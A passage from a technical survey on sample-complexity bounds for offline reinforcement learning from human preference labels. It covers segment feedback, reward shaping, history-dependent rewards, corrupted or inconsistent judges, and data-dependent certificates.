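where ε_stat collects statistical and approximation errors. The user would have to know the coverage coefficient C_st to compute this. Leaving C_st + 1 out of the formula keeps the rate at 1/√n and only replaces √C_st in the bound with C_st.

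The rounds of policy updates are harder to deal with. Kang and Oh attribute APPO's 1/ε⁴ rate to the bias that its pessimism accumulates over these rounds, and OPAC's rounds may also prevent it from reaching the faster rate.

For single decisions, χPO uses one fit instead of repeated rounds, because its χ² penalty provides the pessimism. A penalty that does the same at each step in random environments might solve the problem. Another approach would be to bound in advance the factor in Wang and Zhou's 1/ε² bound that depends on the training run. A proof that no efficient algorithm can beat 1/ε⁴ would also settle the question.

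### Direct methods in random environments

CPL's published theorem assumes unlimited labels, but a finite-sample bound follows from a few lines of algebra if the data cover every policy. Suppose judges follow the regret model and compare whole episodes without discounting. The data come from one Markov policy, and the policy class Π contains π⋆, the best policy for the objective J, which adds a bonus for randomness to the return. Let G be the sum of T log π̂(a | s) − T log π⋆(a | s) along a trajectory. Then

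J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[G] ≤ E_π̂[G] − E_π⋆[G].

The equality is a standard identity for this objective. The inequality holds because E_π⋆[G] is minus a sum of KL divergences, so it is never positive. A constant added to G cancels on the right-hand side, so it doesn't matter that labels reveal only differences in G.

The right side compares a summed error under two policies, which the per-step inequality for whole-trajectory comparisons can bound. With the usual maximum-likelihood error, the shortfall is of the order of

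κ √( H C log(|Π|/δ) / M ),

where C is the larger of the per-step coverage coefficients of π̂ and π⋆. Random transitions do no harm here, but the policies in Π must keep their action probabilities away from zero.

A bound that requires coverage of π⋆ alone remains open. The example with a never-compared third action showed that plain CPL can't have one. The factor b that Hejna and colleagues added favors actions in the data, but it also moves the optimum. One solution would be a penalty whose effect on the optimum provably vanishes as labels accumulate. Such a result could also help later methods, such as the one in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which presents CPL as groundwork.

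IPL has a more basic problem when it uses the logged next state. Consider again a safe action that returns 6 and a risky one that returns 9 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Let the reward arrive one step later, in a state with only one available action. Without discounting, the implied rewards along a trajectory add up to

[Q(s, a) − V(s′)] + Q(s′, a′) = Q(s, a),

because V(s′) equals Q(s′, a′) when there is only one action. The risky action therefore gets the same score whether it wins or loses.

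Judges who compare returns prefer the risky trajectory 57% of the time. With unlimited labels and a small penalty on implied rewards, IPL assigns the risky action a value about 0.3 higher than the safe one, although the risky action's average return is 0.6 lower. More data can't correct this error, so no sample-complexity bound can hold in general for this version of IPL.

A version of IPL that averages V(s′) under a learned transition model would distinguish wins from losses. PVO's proof would then carry over almost directly under all-policy coverage, with IPL's likelihood loss replacing the separate reward model. The missing step is to show how errors in the transition model affect the likelihood.

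### Labels on short segments

Most theorems are about feedback on whole episodes, while most experiments compare short clips. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du and Mannor, 2025) studies an intermediate case for a learner that can keep collecting data. It divides each episode into m segments and gives the learner one label per segment, either the sum of the segment's rewards or a binary outcome. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds that more segments speed up learning from binary labels but barely help with sums.

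The sigmoid is a likely explanation. κ is about 22,000 for whole episodes if returns range up to 10, but about 5 for a segment if each of ten segments can earn up to 1.

The same effect should help offline learners. Suppose episodes have a fixed length, one Markov policy produced the data, and judges consider only the rewards inside a clip. The per-step inequality then applies to each block of L steps separately, and the errors of the H/L blocks add up. With ten blocks, summing the errors raises the number of labels in the bound about tenfold, but the smaller κ cuts it by a factor of about 19 million. If judges behave this way, a bound for short clips could therefore be proved, and it would be much better than the bounds for whole episodes.

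How best to divide an episode into segments remains unclear. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* allows segments of different lengths and gets its smallest bound when the lengths are equal. The paper leaves open whether this is a property of the problem itself or a result of the method of proof.

People probably judge a clip by more than the rewards inside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

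Judges can take later consequences into account without changing the ranking of policies. Let Φ(s) be a judge's estimate of how promising state s is. If the judge adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, the added terms cancel over a full episode except at the two ends. The ranking therefore stays the same even if Φ is wrong, as long as Φ has the same value at the end of every episode. Andrew Ng and colleagues described this method, called potential-based reward shaping, in 1999. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* notes that choosing the true optimal value V⋆ as Φ yields the optimal advantage A⋆.

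The table applies this to episodes of equal length.

| How the judge scores a clip | Step reward that explains the labels | Does it rank policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | r⋆ | Yes |
| Sum of rewards, plus progress from the first state to the last | r⋆ + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | Yes |
| Sum of optimal advantages (regret model) | A⋆ | Yes |
| Sum of rewards, plus the promise of the last state | Generally none | Not reliably |

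In the first three cases, a bound for return-based labels carries over if the reward class contains the function in the middle column. The last case is different because a clip of the gripper waiting beside a drawer handle would be preferred to one of it moving from far away to halfway there. The reward model could then learn to reward waiting.

A theorem is still missing for judges who weigh unseen consequences in an unknown way, or who differ in how they weigh them. Its error term should measure how far the judges' labels are from the labels that some shaped reward would produce.

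Episodes that can end early worsen the problem. The best action in each state has a true advantage of exactly 0, but comparisons of equally long clips can't detect a constant added to every estimate. If the estimates are all 0.01 too high, a policy that treats them as rewards can earn more by circling forever than by finishing. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds. Using the estimates as rewards and taking the action with the highest estimate gave different results in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better method was predictable from whether the estimates around the best loop summed to more than 0 and whether the true optimal policy ends the episode.

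Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward from then on, moved the estimates closer to the right level but did not fully correct them. A bound for such tasks would have to control the total error around every loop as well as the average error in the data.

### Logs from several policies

Two conditions are known to give a guarantee for pooled logs. Either the log covers the target policy's whole trajectories, or one contributing policy covers the target by itself. Neither is necessary. Suppose a task has two steps, one state and two actions, a and b. One operator chooses at random at the first step and then always plays a. The other always plays a at the first step and then chooses at random.

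The log never contains b twice in a row, and neither operator covers a policy that plays b twice. But comparing (b, a) with (a, a) shows what b is worth at the first step, and comparing (a, b) with (a, a) shows what it is worth at the second. If the return is a sum of step rewards, these two differences determine the return of (b, b).

A useful theorem would distinguish this log from one in which the demonstrators' habits hide the rewards. FREEHAND's coefficient C_r does so, but computing it requires a search over the whole reward class. We still need a condition that one can calculate from the operators' policies or estimate from the log. It should also allow for human operators, who remember earlier steps, so even a single operator may not follow a Markov policy. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pools labels across different robot tasks, and a bound for that would also need a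 measure of how similar the tasks are.

### Rewards that depend on history

Ren and Xie show how hard history-dependent rewards can be. In their all-success objective, each step either succeeds or fails, and a trajectory returns 1 only if every step succeeds. The task resembles a combination lock with H binary digits. If the log contains random attempts, each digit is right half the time, so C_st is 2. But only one attempt in 2^H opens the lock, and all the others get the same label.

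They prove that for every learner with n labeled trajectories, there is such a task on which the expected shortfall is at least

¼ (1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

Getting below 1/8 therefore takes at least 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is about 8.4 million for 25 steps. If each step were labeled, one attempt would reveal the combination. Comparisons wouldn't help, because two failed attempts are tied.

One bit of memory that records whether any step has failed so far would make this an ordinary problem. But the log doesn't contain that bit, and the learner can't compute it without knowing the step rewards.

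To describe which objectives are learnable, Ren and Xie define two coefficients. The reward process coefficient measures how much information about step rewards gets lost in the outcome. It is the largest value, over pairs of different candidate rewards r and r′, of

Σ_h E_μ[ (r_h − r′_h)² ] / E_μ[ (R(τ; r) − R(τ; r′))² ],

where R(τ; r) is the outcome of trajectory τ under r. Take two locks whose digits all differ. Their step rewards differ at every step, so the numerator is H, but their outcomes differ on only two of the 2^H trajectories. The coefficient is therefore at least H · 2^(H−1), or about 419 million for 25 steps.

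The Bellman inverse coefficient has the same numerator. Its denominator is the squared difference between the one-step value targets under r and r′, summed over steps, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all rewards, policies and value functions. For ordinary returns it equals 1, because changing the reward changes the target by the same amount. In the all-success objective, the target is the current reward times the estimated chance of later success. If that chance is 10%, changing the reward by 1 changes the target by 0.1, and the ratio of squares is 100.

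The number of trajectories that a generalized version of OPAC needs is polynomial in H under two conditions. Both coefficients must be polynomial in H, and the outcome from each step onward must have the form a · (outcome of the later steps) + b, where a and b depend on the current reward and a lies between 0 and 1. For sums, a is always 1, while for all-success, a is the current reward and b is 0.

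These conditions are sufficient, but a task with a large coefficient isn't necessarily hard. With ordinary returns, moving 0.1 of reward from one step to another can leave every outcome unchanged. If the reward class contains both versions, the reward process coefficient is infinite, even though the original OPAC can learn the task. A sharper coefficient would count only differences that affect which policy is best.

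The theorem also requires numerical outcomes and, as Ren and Xie acknowledge, a learner that already knows the rule for combining step rewards. Preference Transformer has to learn how earlier steps matter from comparisons alone. A bound for rewards that depend on a small, unrecorded memory would be a good first step. It would have to exclude tasks like the lock, for example by requiring that the log contain enough successes.

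### Judges who don't follow the Bradley–Terry model

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) is the clearest offline result on wrong labels in tasks with many steps. It assumes that a fixed share of the pairs is corrupt because someone flipped the label or altered the trajectories' features. The method learns a set of plausible rewards and then a pessimistic policy over that set. It uses an offline learner that tolerates corrupted data as a subroutine, and how it does so depends on coverage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies the problem with several agents.

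Corrupted labels limit how accurate any learner can be. Suppose judges prefer A to B 55% of the time, which corresponds to a return difference of 0.2. An adversary who changes 5% of the labels can make the result an even split. The adversary can do the same when B is better by 0.2, so no number of comparisons can tell the two cases apart. If the best action appears in only 5% of the pairs, the adversary can falsify every comparison that includes it. An ideal theorem would give the smallest unavoidable error for each combination of corruption and coverage, and an efficient algorithm that attains it.

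Even a judge who makes no mistakes can be a problem, because error-free rankings don't show how much better one outcome is than another. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one either gains some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. An error-free judge who compares outcomes ranks the gain first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. The ranking is the same whether the gain is 9 or 11, but the safe action is better if it is 9 and the risky one is better if it is 11. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge would sometimes make mistakes, and their frequency would reveal the size of the differences.

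Error-free comparisons of whole episodes are enough to identify the best trajectory when transitions are deterministic and the start is fixed. The paper shows that comparisons of short clips can fail to identify it even under these conditions. This matters for the robot-arm benchmarks, where a program generates error-free labels. A theorem for such labels would have to state which tasks can be solved from the ranking of the clips alone.

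Disagreement between people has much the same effect as luck. Suppose 60% of judges value A three points above B, and the other 40% value B six points above A. A wins 57% of the comparisons, although B is worth 0.6 points more on average. If each label comes with the judge's identity, the learner can fit a separate reward for each person, but this takes many more labels.

Even then, the Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish strong preferences from consistent answers, so someone who answers more carefully appears to care more. To define a near-optimal policy for a group, a theorem would therefore have to specify whose interests count and on what scale.

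*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) bounds the error of a learner that starts from a rater's stored preferences and then continues online. The quality of that start depends on the number of comparisons and on two parameters that describe the rater's competence. An offline version for many raters of unknown competence would fit most real datasets better.

### Bounds that depend on the data at hand

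For linear rewards, classical large-sample theory avoids the worst-case κ because it weights each comparison by the sigmoid's slope at that comparison's return difference.

But this result is asymptotic, and the sample size at which it becomes accurate may depend on κ. The missing theorem would hold at every sample size, for general reward classes and with coverage of one good policy. There are precedents in related problems. Ren and Xie cite instance-dependent bounds for offline learning with observed rewards, and Yang and colleagues, who developed OPRIDE, cite a 2020 analysis of one-step preference learning that accounts for the gaps between options. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasizes optimal sample sizes across the full range of accuracy levels, and a preference bound should meet the same standard.

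A user would benefit even more from a bound computed from the log. FREEHAND provides one in principle, because if the dynamics are known, the chosen policy's worst-case score is, with high probability, a lower bound on its true improvement over the behavior policy. Computing this bound requires neither κ nor a coverage coefficient.

A very flexible class of neural-network rewards makes almost any reward plausible, so the lower bound may be too low to be useful. If gradient descent misses the worst plausible reward, the computed bound is too high and the guarantee is false. A valid certificate needs a method whose errors can only make the bound too low.

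Such a certificate could show that a policy improves on the logged behavior, but it usually could not show that the policy is close to optimal. If an action never appears in the log, the data cannot rule out that the action is excellent.

Researchers could test a proposed certificate in a simulator by computing it on several hundred independently generated datasets. It should exceed the policy's true lead on at most about 5% of them. To be useful, it should also be clearly above zero with about 1,000 labels.
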